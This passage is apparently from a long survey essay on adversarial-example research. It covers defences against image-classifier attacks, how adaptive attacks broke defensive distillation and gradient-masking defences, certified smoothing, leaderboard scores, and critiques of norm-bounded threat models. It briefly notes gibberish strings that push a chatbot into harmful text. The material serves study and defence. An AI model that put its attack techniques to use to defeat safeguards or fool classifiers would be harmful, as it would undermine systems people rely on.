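The CIFAR-10 network got more than half of the attacked images wrong. It was also less accurate on ordinary images than the same architecture with ordinary training, which reached 95.2%. Networks that were too small gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Still, Mądry and colleagues wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach", and they publicly challenged others to attack their models.

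### Defences that hid the gradient

Most other defences of the period did much worse than their inventors believed. A well-known case is defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities that an earlier network assigned to each label. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it stopped both the fast gradient sign method and the attack used in its original tests. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified attack could make a distilled network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of digit images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

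The reason is the softmax, the last stage of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities. Distillation makes the scores very large. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2 points. The softmax gives it a probability of 88%, and small changes to the image visibly change that probability. If it leads by 50 points, the probability differs from 100% by about 2 in 10²², which a computer normally rounds away. The gradient then becomes zero and no longer shows how to change the image to cause an error. An attacker can divide all the scores by 25, which restores the 2-point lead without changing which label wins, so the attack can find errors that the distilled classifier was already making.

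A month later, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Distillation's inventors had reported that the defence cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner also evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

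OpenAI illustrated the underlying mistake, which researchers call gradient masking, with a classifier that normally reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and is changed to report only "airplane". A tiny change to the image then has no visible effect on the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker can train a substitute that does have a gradient, find images that fool it, and try the same images on the original.

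Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this fault in nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers reported resistance to attackers with full access to the model, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden or misleading gradients. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

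Their methods were fairly simple. Some defences clean up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run this step normally when computing the model's output and skip it when computing the gradient. Other defences alter the image at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Still others run a long optimisation on each image, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of different variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the optimisation.

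The six broken defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack when tested without any adversarial training that their inventors had combined with them. The two papers whose defences did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. One described the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, which kept 47% accuracy, so its original claim held.

With distillation and the ten detectors, this makes 18 published defences that were weaker than reported, all within about two years.

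### Why the attack has to fit the defence

The defences failed for a common reason. Their inventors had mostly tested them against existing attacks, which only shows that a defence stops attackers who don't know about it. Goodfellow puts this in terms of who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender does, the attacker can study the defence, which is mainly why the problem remained unsolved. The defender also has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

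Researchers therefore began to expect every new defence to face adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences whose inventors tried such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all. Each defence had to illustrate a different idea, so the thirteen were not a random sample, but they reported on every defence they had initially selected.

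Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, most of which their inventors had already tried to break. Many inventors had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without fitting it to the new defence. Others had maximised a quantity that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Some had combined a new idea with adversarial training but trained on too weak an attack, which left their defences less resistant than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools. Against detectors, for example, they could alter an image until the network's internal features matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, leaving little difference to detect. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

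In a post about the same work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was discouraged to find defences failing for the same reasons as before. He partly blamed incentives, because a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Each major conference was also receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them.

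### Defences with a proof

One way to end this cycle is to prove that no permitted change can alter the network's answer. Exact methods can do this for small networks, but as of 2019 nobody had scaled them beyond about 100,000 internal units. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this difficulty by treating the network as a black box.

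Their method builds a new classifier from an existing one. To label an image, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the original classifier gives the top label to a proportion p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half. With two possible labels, the new classifier's answer cannot change as long as the L2 length of the attacker's change is below

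$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve to its left. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the label "cat", R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If 99% do, it is 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would give these same votes. This turns out to be one with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Moving the image towards that boundary reduces the vote for the top label to

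$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. No other classifier with the same votes can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any network, however large. It is also the best possible guarantee from the votes alone. Because the computer can only estimate p by sampling, there is a small chance of error, which the user can make as low as desired.

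On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method guaranteed correct answers on 49% of images for changes with an L2 length below 0.5, and on 12% for changes below 3. A length of 0.5 is very small for such images. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of that length would alter each value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists small guaranteed distances and heavy computation as drawbacks of the approach in 2026. The proof ends the cycle of defence and refutation only for changes within the guaranteed distance.

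### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use the same test. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy, and its maintainers count over 3,000 papers on the subject. It excludes models that generally have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation on each input. These rules correspond closely to the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found. RobustBench evaluates every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Because these attacks could miss weaknesses, the maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks from outside.

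*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. As of July 2026, the highest AutoAttack score was 75.28%, achieved by a 2024 model that also classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly. That model uses the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations in its internal features around their average values.

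The 75.28% figure warrants a little caution, because blocking small variations can also flatten the gradient that an attack follows. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a different model, by Bartoldson and others, in first place. This may be because the leaderboard tracks the best known robust accuracy, which a successful adaptive attack can push below the AutoAttack score. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, but for a model that makes random choices and so would not qualify.

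Even at 75.28%, changes that people can barely see still fool the best model on about a quarter of images. That is nevertheless roughly 30 percentage points better than in 2017, on what is probably a harder test. The improvement also has a cost in ordinary accuracy, where the best undefended model reaches 99.5%. Goodfellow suggested weighing the two by asking what share of inputs would have to be attacks before the defended model made fewer errors overall. If the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, the answer here is

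$$\frac{99.5-93.6}{(99.5-93.6)+75.28}\approx 7.3\%.$$

Few ordinary uses of an image classifier would face attacks that often, though a security system might.

Researchers are still working on faster adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) concerns a fast method that collapses in about half of its runs. With a safeguard against collapse, a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit of 8/255.

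### How the work came to count as AI safety

In February 2017, before most of these refutations, OpenAI described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term", and as hard enough to need serious research. OpenAI wrote that people who think about AI safety usually ask how to make agents much more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intend. It said adversarial examples offer "some traction" on this larger problem because they show that simple algorithms already behave in unintended ways.

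The post supported this partly with results on agents. Earlier that month, Huang, Papernot and colleagues had reported in *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) that changes too small for people to notice could sharply reduce the performance of trained game-playing agents. In Pong, for instance, an altered picture of the screen could make an agent move its paddle down when it should have moved it up.

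The wording recalls the title of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published eight months earlier, but adversarial examples were not one of that paper's five problems. Both of the 2016 lists mentioned them only under other headings, and Amodei and colleagues treated outside attackers as a security matter and set them aside. An altered stop sign that fools a car would therefore have counted as a security problem in 2016. Such an error would have been closer to a safety problem if the AI system itself had found it while searching for reward.

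OpenAI's post connects the two subjects on the grounds that both involve behaviour that designers did not intend. That is a good reason to study adversarial examples as evidence of how models fail, but a weaker reason to expect that a classifier trained to withstand them would also cope with an unfamiliar office, or that an agent would notice that a bridge had moved. OpenAI did not claim this; it called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" and said that many other aspects would need attention.

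Others in AI safety were following the research too. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote "AI Safety Gridworlds" later in 2017, reviewed the new papers for the Future of Life Institute in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017), where she described the subject as "security". She was worried by attacks that survived being printed and photographed, and by others that might stop a self-driving car from recognising pedestrians. Some results encouraged her. When an attack made one network misclassify a school bus as a crocodile, for example, another network made the same error at most 4% of the time. Larger networks gained more from adversarial training, and new detectors seemed to work well, at least against attacks no stronger than those they were trained on.

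She concluded on 1 May that attacks were still ahead but that defence was "starting to catch up". The paper describing attacks that defeated ten detectors came out the same month.

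## Why the norm-bounded problem attracted so much of the work

Krakovna's review appeared in May 2017, just as the number of papers on adversarial examples began to rise steeply. Carlini, who broke many of the early defences, kept a public list of these papers. Carlini's reading guide (2018), last updated in November 2019, gives the list's length as "1000+". Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, expected the number of papers to pass 8,000 by 2024. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. If the 2019 figure was close to 1,000, the list doubled in length about every year and a half.

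Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, compared this work with other safety topics using a CSET database that groups papers by their citations to one another. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained terms from a list of safety keywords, then discarded those that were mostly about something else. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers in all. The largest had 4,406 papers, nearly all on creating or resisting adversarial examples. Only two others concerned robustness. One, with 967 papers, mixed adversarial examples with other attacks, such as tampering with training data, and the other, with 781, mainly covered testing and verification. The three robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017.

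For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three research databases for papers published up to 2019. They report strong growth in research on adversarial robustness and describe distributional shift as an emerging topic. They describe safe exploration both as growing strongly and as emerging.

### What the counts leave out

These comparisons are less fair than they look. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their keyword list because researchers use the term in many areas of machine learning. Juric and colleagues searched for papers on adversarial robustness using only the phrase "adversarial examples", but they required papers on distributional shift to contain "distributional shift", "artificial intelligence", and either "generalization" or "safety".

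Such searches probably miss most of the work in two large fields. Researchers in domain adaptation use data from a new setting to adjust a model to it, and researchers in anomaly detection look for inputs that do not fit a known pattern. Both groups were working on parts of the problem that Amodei and colleagues had described, but they seldom called it AI safety.

The evidence on safe exploration is somewhat better. Toner and Acharya did search for that term, and no cluster devoted to it reached even their shortlist. But they grouped papers by citation, so some of this work may be in larger clusters on reinforcement learning.

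Carlini's list, by contrast, is too broad, because it covers more than norm-bounded changes. Mangal and colleagues, for example, treat gibberish strings that make a chatbot produce harmful text as adversarial examples. Nobody seems to have counted the norm-bounded papers separately. The norm-bounded formulation has lasted, though. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists three norms in use, L0, L2 and L∞, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes a search inside an Lp ball as the common way to define an attack.

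A review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), *AI Safety for Everyone*, found the reverse ranking. They selected 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers whose authors gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive, then sorted them into eight types of risk. Noise and outliers had the most papers, while unsafe exploration ranked fifth, adversarial attacks sixth and changing distributions seventh. They excluded most preprints, which may have lowered the count for adversarial attacks.

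Adversarial examples therefore dominated the research that people called robustness, but probably not the smaller set of papers that aimed to make AI safe. The question is why so many machine learning researchers who wanted to work on robustness, whatever their motives, chose to study adversarial examples.

### Reasons the researchers gave

The best-documented reason is that norm-bounded tests don't require new labels. A researcher can test a classifier on an input only if somebody knows the right answer. Goodfellow wanted to test classifiers on arbitrary images, because an attacker can submit anything, but labeling them is slow and expensive. If a change to a photograph is too small to change the right answer, the researcher can reuse the original label for every altered version. Goodfellow called the resulting test a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly in biology.

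On this account, the changes were small only as a side effect. Goodfellow wanted ε to be as large as possible without altering the class, so that the test would cover more of the space of possible images. He called it a common misconception that the changes should be small so that people cannot see them. Mangal and colleagues, by contrast, say the limit was originally meant to keep changes imperceptible. Both accounts have some basis, since Szegedy and colleagues had emphasised imperceptible changes in 2013. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, attributes the toy problem with easy evaluation to his 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy. These recollections date from four years later, but they come from one of the people who made the choice.

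A competition at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference, shows how much labelling the method saves. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran it. The organisers collected 5,000 new images for the final round, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams submitted 156 attack programs and 107 defences. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, depending on the batch, and the organisers' software cut back any larger change. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence ranking, so each defence was tested on 725,000 altered images without anyone having to label them.

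Adversarial training also depends on reusing the original labels. A hundred passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with a new attack on each image every time, produce 5 million altered images, and each gets its correct label from the image it was made from.

Goodfellow also thought these games attracted attention because they were simple to state and extremely hard for a defender to win. In *Breaking things is easy*, published in December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow stressed how easily an attacker could break systems that otherwise worked well, and said they hoped to inspire "a new generation of researchers" to join the field.

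Their blog shared its name with CleverHans, their free library of attack programs. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language. Goodfellow says the story inspired many people in the field, because adversarial examples likewise show that algorithms can get the right answer for the wrong reason. The horse's mistake seems closer to that of the tank classifier that relied on brightness, because a questioner who stood perfectly still would have exposed him, but a slightly altered question might not have.

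In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) say they wanted shared code because a high score may reflect a good defence or just a weak attack when laboratories each write their own version of the attack. The report includes a sample sentence for reporting results in publications, with the library version, the attack, ε and one accuracy figure. The developers promised to change the library's main version number whenever they fixed a bug that affected published scores.

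*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* cites the number of papers using the Lp measure as evidence that quantifiable rules make follow-up research easier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that a precise limit on the attacker makes a claim falsifiable. If a researcher reports 47% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, anyone with the model can try to find more errors within that limit.

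Some researchers also had safety in mind. Kurakin and colleagues argued that people might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful AI systems, and called robustness to adversarial examples "an important part of the AI safety problem".

### A number that was easy to compute and hard to trust

A single score was less convenient than it seemed. Papernot and colleagues told users of CleverHans that high accuracy on a benchmark assured them of a robust model, but their sample sentence for reporting results gives accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, an attack too weak to show robustness. By 2019, Papernot, Goodfellow and Kurakin had joined Carlini in advising that running existing attacks with standard settings was not enough.

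The competition had a similar weakness. Its organisers ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The defence with the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, finished 24th. The min-max formula concerns the worst permitted change, so the worst-case ranking is arguably closer to it. Even that ranking covers only the submitted attacks, and the attackers had no access to the defences.

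This unreliability probably produced more papers. A failed defence can account for two, one that proposes it and one that breaks it. Carlini and colleagues cite 17 papers to show that most proposed defences soon turned out to have faulty evaluations. Goodfellow considered many of the broken defences useful because they led to stronger attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes the process less favourably, as "cycles of falsification" that can occur when the main measure is too hard to compute exactly.

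Earlier work also influenced later benchmarks. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) say they began with L∞ and L2 limits because those were the most studied settings. They took their values of ε from the existing literature. These choices were sensible for a leaderboard, but they made it easier to keep working on the same problem. Their code also lets a user obtain a model's robust accuracy with two lines of Python.

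### Other likely reasons

Several other explanations fit the history, although they rest more on inference than on researchers' own statements. The most convincing is that researchers can use a model's gradient to generate difficult test cases for it. Testing a tumour classifier on small changes to images requires only the classifier and the images already at hand, whereas testing it on a new hospital requires images from that hospital. Researchers can also generate new cases for each model, while a fixed set of difficult images becomes less informative as developers tune their models to it.

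Attacks on published models were especially easy to study. Croce and colleagues observe that people tested new L∞ attacks so often on the public models of Mądry and colleagues and of one later group that some attacks may have become specialised to them.

The small size of MNIST and CIFAR-10 is a weaker explanation. It let researchers run experiments without a large computing budget, but anyone studying unfamiliar inputs could use the same images. The version of adversarial training that worked also needed far more computation than ordinary training, which offset some of this advantage.

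The problem lends itself to theorems because its central definition involves so little. A classifier is locally robust at an image if every image within distance ε gets the same label. A mathematician can study this property without knowing the right label or what images the classifier will meet in use. Suppose that the label depends on whether a score g(x) is positive, and that K is the most the score can change per unit of distance. Then

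$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le K\,\|\delta\|,$$

so the label cannot flip while ‖δ‖ is less than |g(x)|/K. For a linear classifier under the L∞ norm, K is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the rule used earlier for the tank classifiers. For a deep network, finding a K small enough to be useful is much harder. Mangal and colleagues think that training networks with this bound in mind may be the most promising way to combine accuracy with proof.

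Other robustness problems had theorems too, including theorems about learners that can answer "I don't know". But unlike randomised smoothing, the methods those theorems covered did not extend to large neural networks. Smoothing was introduced in 2019, about two years after the number of papers began to rise sharply, so it helps explain the field's continued growth more than the initial rise.

Some of the funding also came too late to explain why work on the problem took off. The US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, made a series of grants for adversarial robustness research around 2021. Earlier support came from people interested in security and in machine learning generally. The CleverHans report acknowledges sponsorship from the US Army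 Research Laboratory under a cybersecurity agreement, and Google provided 100 virtual machines for the final evaluation of the 2017 competition.

The shared tools appeared at about the right time to influence the work. CleverHans dates from 2016, and Croce and colleagues later listed seven libraries of attacks. The organisers of a follow-up competition, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), included a developer of CleverHans, a developer of the rival library Foolbox and the lead organiser of the 2017 contest. So a fairly small group was building much of what newcomers needed.

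### What the other problems had

The other problems on the safety lists also had benchmarks, but for each benchmark, its designers had to settle questions that a norm limit avoids.

Out-of-distribution detection had a simple starting point as early as October 2016, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their method uses the highest probability a classifier gives to any label. If that probability is low, the system treats the image as unfamiliar or the classifier's answer as probably wrong. One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%.

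Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.70 and 0.50. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the result is 83%. Replacing the unfamiliar images with random noise that scores 0.40 and 0.30 raises the result to 100%, although the classifier has not changed. The designers therefore have to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of handwritten digits on images that included characters from other alphabets, black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 photographs and artificial noise. No such collection can represent every input a system might receive.

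This baseline weakens the idea that other problems lacked a test that was easy to run. The only new labels it needed were which collection each image came from, and it ran on the same small datasets. It also attracted a substantial following, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list it among the influential papers in their largest category, noise and outliers. But a low score on one collection of unfamiliar images does not refute a claim about another collection, and the test had no opponent searching for the detector's worst mistakes.

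Safe exploration got a larger benchmark in 2019. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym with their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated robots move to a target, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The agent receives a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe events, and its goal is to

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

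where π is the agent's way of choosing actions, Jᵣ its average total reward, J꜀ its average total cost and d the permitted cost. The designers had to decide which events were unsafe, how much each should cost and how large d should be. Two numbers at the end of training were not enough either, because an agent may become safe only after many accidents. Ray and his co-authors therefore also measured the cost over the whole of training. An agent that does better on one of the three measures may do worse on another. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues were cheaper to run, but their designers likewise had to write a hidden performance function for every environment.

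WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in December 2020, addresses natural shifts. It grew to ten datasets, including tissue images from different hospitals, photographs from wildlife cameras, and satellite pictures from different years and regions. In the hospital task, developers train a classifier to find tumours in images from three hospitals, then test it on images from another. With ordinary training, the classifier correctly labelled about 93% of new images from the original hospitals but only about 70% of those from the test hospital.

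The lower score might not be due to the shift, since images from the new hospital might simply be harder to classify. The designers therefore had to look for a suitable comparison, such as a model trained on data from the new setting. They also needed different measures for different tasks, such as average accuracy at the new hospital but accuracy in the worst region for satellite pictures. A good result at one hospital does not guarantee a good result at the next, and the only way to check is to collect more data.

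| Test | What it scores | Where difficult cases come from | What designers must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, 2020 | Accuracy after an attack within the limit | An attack program run on the model | The norm and ε |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, 2016 | How well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Other datasets and artificial noise | What counts as unfamiliar |
| Safety Gym, 2019 | Reward, final cost and cost during training | Hazards in a simulator | What is unsafe and how much cost to allow |
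| WILDS, 2020 | A measure suited to each dataset | Data from new places, people or times | How to divide the data, and how to separate a shift from a harder test |

The norm and ε are choices too, and a different ε gives a different score. But once researchers had agreed on both, anyone could generate tests for a new model without collecting or labelling new data. Safety Gym and WILDS also appeared two or three years after research on adversarial examples had begun to grow quickly, when that field already had tools, competitions and published models to attack.

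Toner and Acharya raise the possibility that the prestige of adversarial examples led people to neglect related problems. Their data cannot settle this, partly because of the missing keyword. It is also unclear how many people who studied small perturbations would otherwise have worked on unfamiliar situations. Some came from computer security and might have studied another kind of attack instead.

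### The case for a tractable problem first

Researchers had serious arguments for starting with this simplified problem. Carlini and colleagues concede that the Lp limit is highly restrictive and that success within it does not imply success against realistic attackers. They argue that failure is more informative, because a model that cannot resist small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Croce and colleagues similarly call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient. Mangal and colleagues add that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing to a person, so a broader test would have no precise rule for which changes to allow.

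Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to search for worst cases when no attacker is present. Suppose a system fails in one situation out of a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it quickly. For safety, this seems a better argument than the one from security, because a rare accident can be as harmful as an attack. However, the search has to cover the right set of situations. If no photograph in a set of office photographs shows a pet, a search through small changes to those photographs will not reach an office with a pet in it.

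The claim that resistance to small changes is necessary also has limits. Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the attacker usually assumed is too strong as well as too weak, since few real attackers can set every pixel exactly. Where nobody can, a system might work acceptably without passing the test. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a system works, since the brightness classifier passes it but fails when the weather changes.

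Goodfellow had hoped for more than a necessary condition. He thought a simple method might solve the problem on images researchers could label easily and also work on images they could not. In June 2018 he called the outcome disappointing, because the best results came from optimising the measured score directly and those defences did not work outside the norm ball. He recommended more research on indirect methods such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers. These methods do not target one particular kind of attack, so they seemed more likely to help against others.

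## The 2018 criticism that real attackers are not confined to small changes

In July 2018, a month after he described this disappointment, Goodfellow joined Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and two other researchers in a broader criticism of the field, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They considered papers that proposed defences against small changes for security reasons, and concluded that these papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security problem.

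Gilmer and colleagues use the broad definition of an adversarial example, which sets no limit on how much the input is changed. Under this definition, a useful threat model has to specify what the attacker wants and knows, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and which inputs the attacker can submit. They call this set of inputs the attacker's action space and distinguish five kinds.

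| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Getting a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | Passing guards and a face recognition camera in disguise |
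| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get that particular match past the filter, but viewers want to watch it and will accept odd cropping or a wide border. Some pirates even film television screens. A spammer has more freedom still, because spam doesn't have to resemble any original message.

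Well over fifty recent defence papers used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, where the attacker starts from a random input and stays within an Lp limit. The closest match in the table is the indistinguishable perturbation, the only action space for which they found no convincing example. They looked for a real product, service or system in which the attacker needed the change to be undetectable. An attacker who can't find an undetectable change that works can make a visible one or start from a different input. Subtlety still often helps attackers, for instance by letting them deny the attack or repeat it for longer. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a suitable case might still be found.

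### The cases that defence papers cited

The most common example was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope anyway with signs that the wind has blown down and with road signs printed on pedestrians' shirts. The altered signs in the best-known experiment were far from subtle, so they hardly followed the standard limit to small changes either.

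At least two papers proposed ways to protect malware detectors against changes to a few of a program's features. But a malware author has no reason to start from a random malicious program or to care how many features change. The program only has to work, and sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

For face recognition, defence papers cited glasses that made a system mistake the wearer for someone else, such as someone allowed into a restricted area. If a guard is on duty, the attacker would do better with a high-quality disguise that fools the guard too. If nobody is watching, the glasses don't need to be discreet. Gilmer and colleagues were more convinced by a version in which guards check that every visitor's face is visible but don't know what the banned people look like. Any disguise that looks like a real face would then work,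 however different it is from the attacker's own.

These arguments are about incentives, and Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches that may miss relevant facts. Direct evidence of what attackers do is fairly limited, though it mostly supports them. Gilmer and colleagues collected cases from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, with objects such as a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. More recently, Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022*, an organiser's account of a hacking competition, reported that the winner of the face recognition contest began by pasting part of the target's photograph into another person's. The system rejected the result until he optimised it further, so his attack combined a large change with the kind of search developed in research on adversarial examples. However, he was competing for a score, and criminals may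 work differently.

### An attacker who changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Some defences make this attack easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD misclassified 12.7% of unmodified photographs, compared with 4.8% for the same architecture with standard training. Someone submitting random photographs would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the defended network and about 21 in the undefended one.

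Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in a subsection under his name alone. For security, he thinks, the total number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces a single altered version of each image, a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify that version. A model can therefore make fewer errors overall and still be easier to exploit. This seems right for an attacker who needs errors on demand. An attacker who needs only one error, on any input, can rely on the test set attack.

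### Whether resisting small changes is a necessary first step

Supporters of the norm-bounded problem can still reply, as Carlini and colleagues did, that a model which fails against small changes will fail against stronger attackers too. The definitions in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) help to make this exact. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that the developer expects an attacker to be able to make from x, and T(x) the set that the real attacker can make. If T(x) contains all of S(x), then

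$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in T(x)} L(\theta,x',y),$$

because the real attacker can do anything the expected one can.

The condition holds for an attacker who uploads image files and can set every pixel, but not for one who knocks over a stop sign. The inequality also holds in only one direction, so a good score against S does not guarantee a good score against T.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount but could not change the digit or anything within two pixels of it. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to find an error.

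Researchers also had reasons other than security to study small changes. Carlini and colleagues wanted to find worst cases even without an attacker. Goodfellow had listed other motives in his June lecture: adversarial examples had temporarily improved ordinary classifiers, a related method had done best in a thorough comparison of ways to learn from partly labelled data, and the subject might help explain human perception.

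Gilmer and colleagues exempted work with such aims from their criticism. They asked researchers either to study a realistic attacker or to give a more specific reason, probably not security, for using the standard rules. Research on accidents would be exempt because accidents involve no attacker, but researchers would still need a reason to think that small worst-case changes resemble the conditions that cause accidents.

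### Harmless changes that a norm measures as large

Another objection is that Lp norms are a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one under any Lp norm. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a solid white bar, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black along its left edge and 20 pixels white along its right edge. The change has an L0 size of 40 and an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Its L2 size is √40, or about 6.3, more than twice the L2 distance of 2.83 between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's comparison.

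Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested how well classifiers cope with such movements. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The attack solves

$$\max_{a,\,b,\,\varphi}\ L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{move}(x;a,b,\varphi),\ y\big),$$

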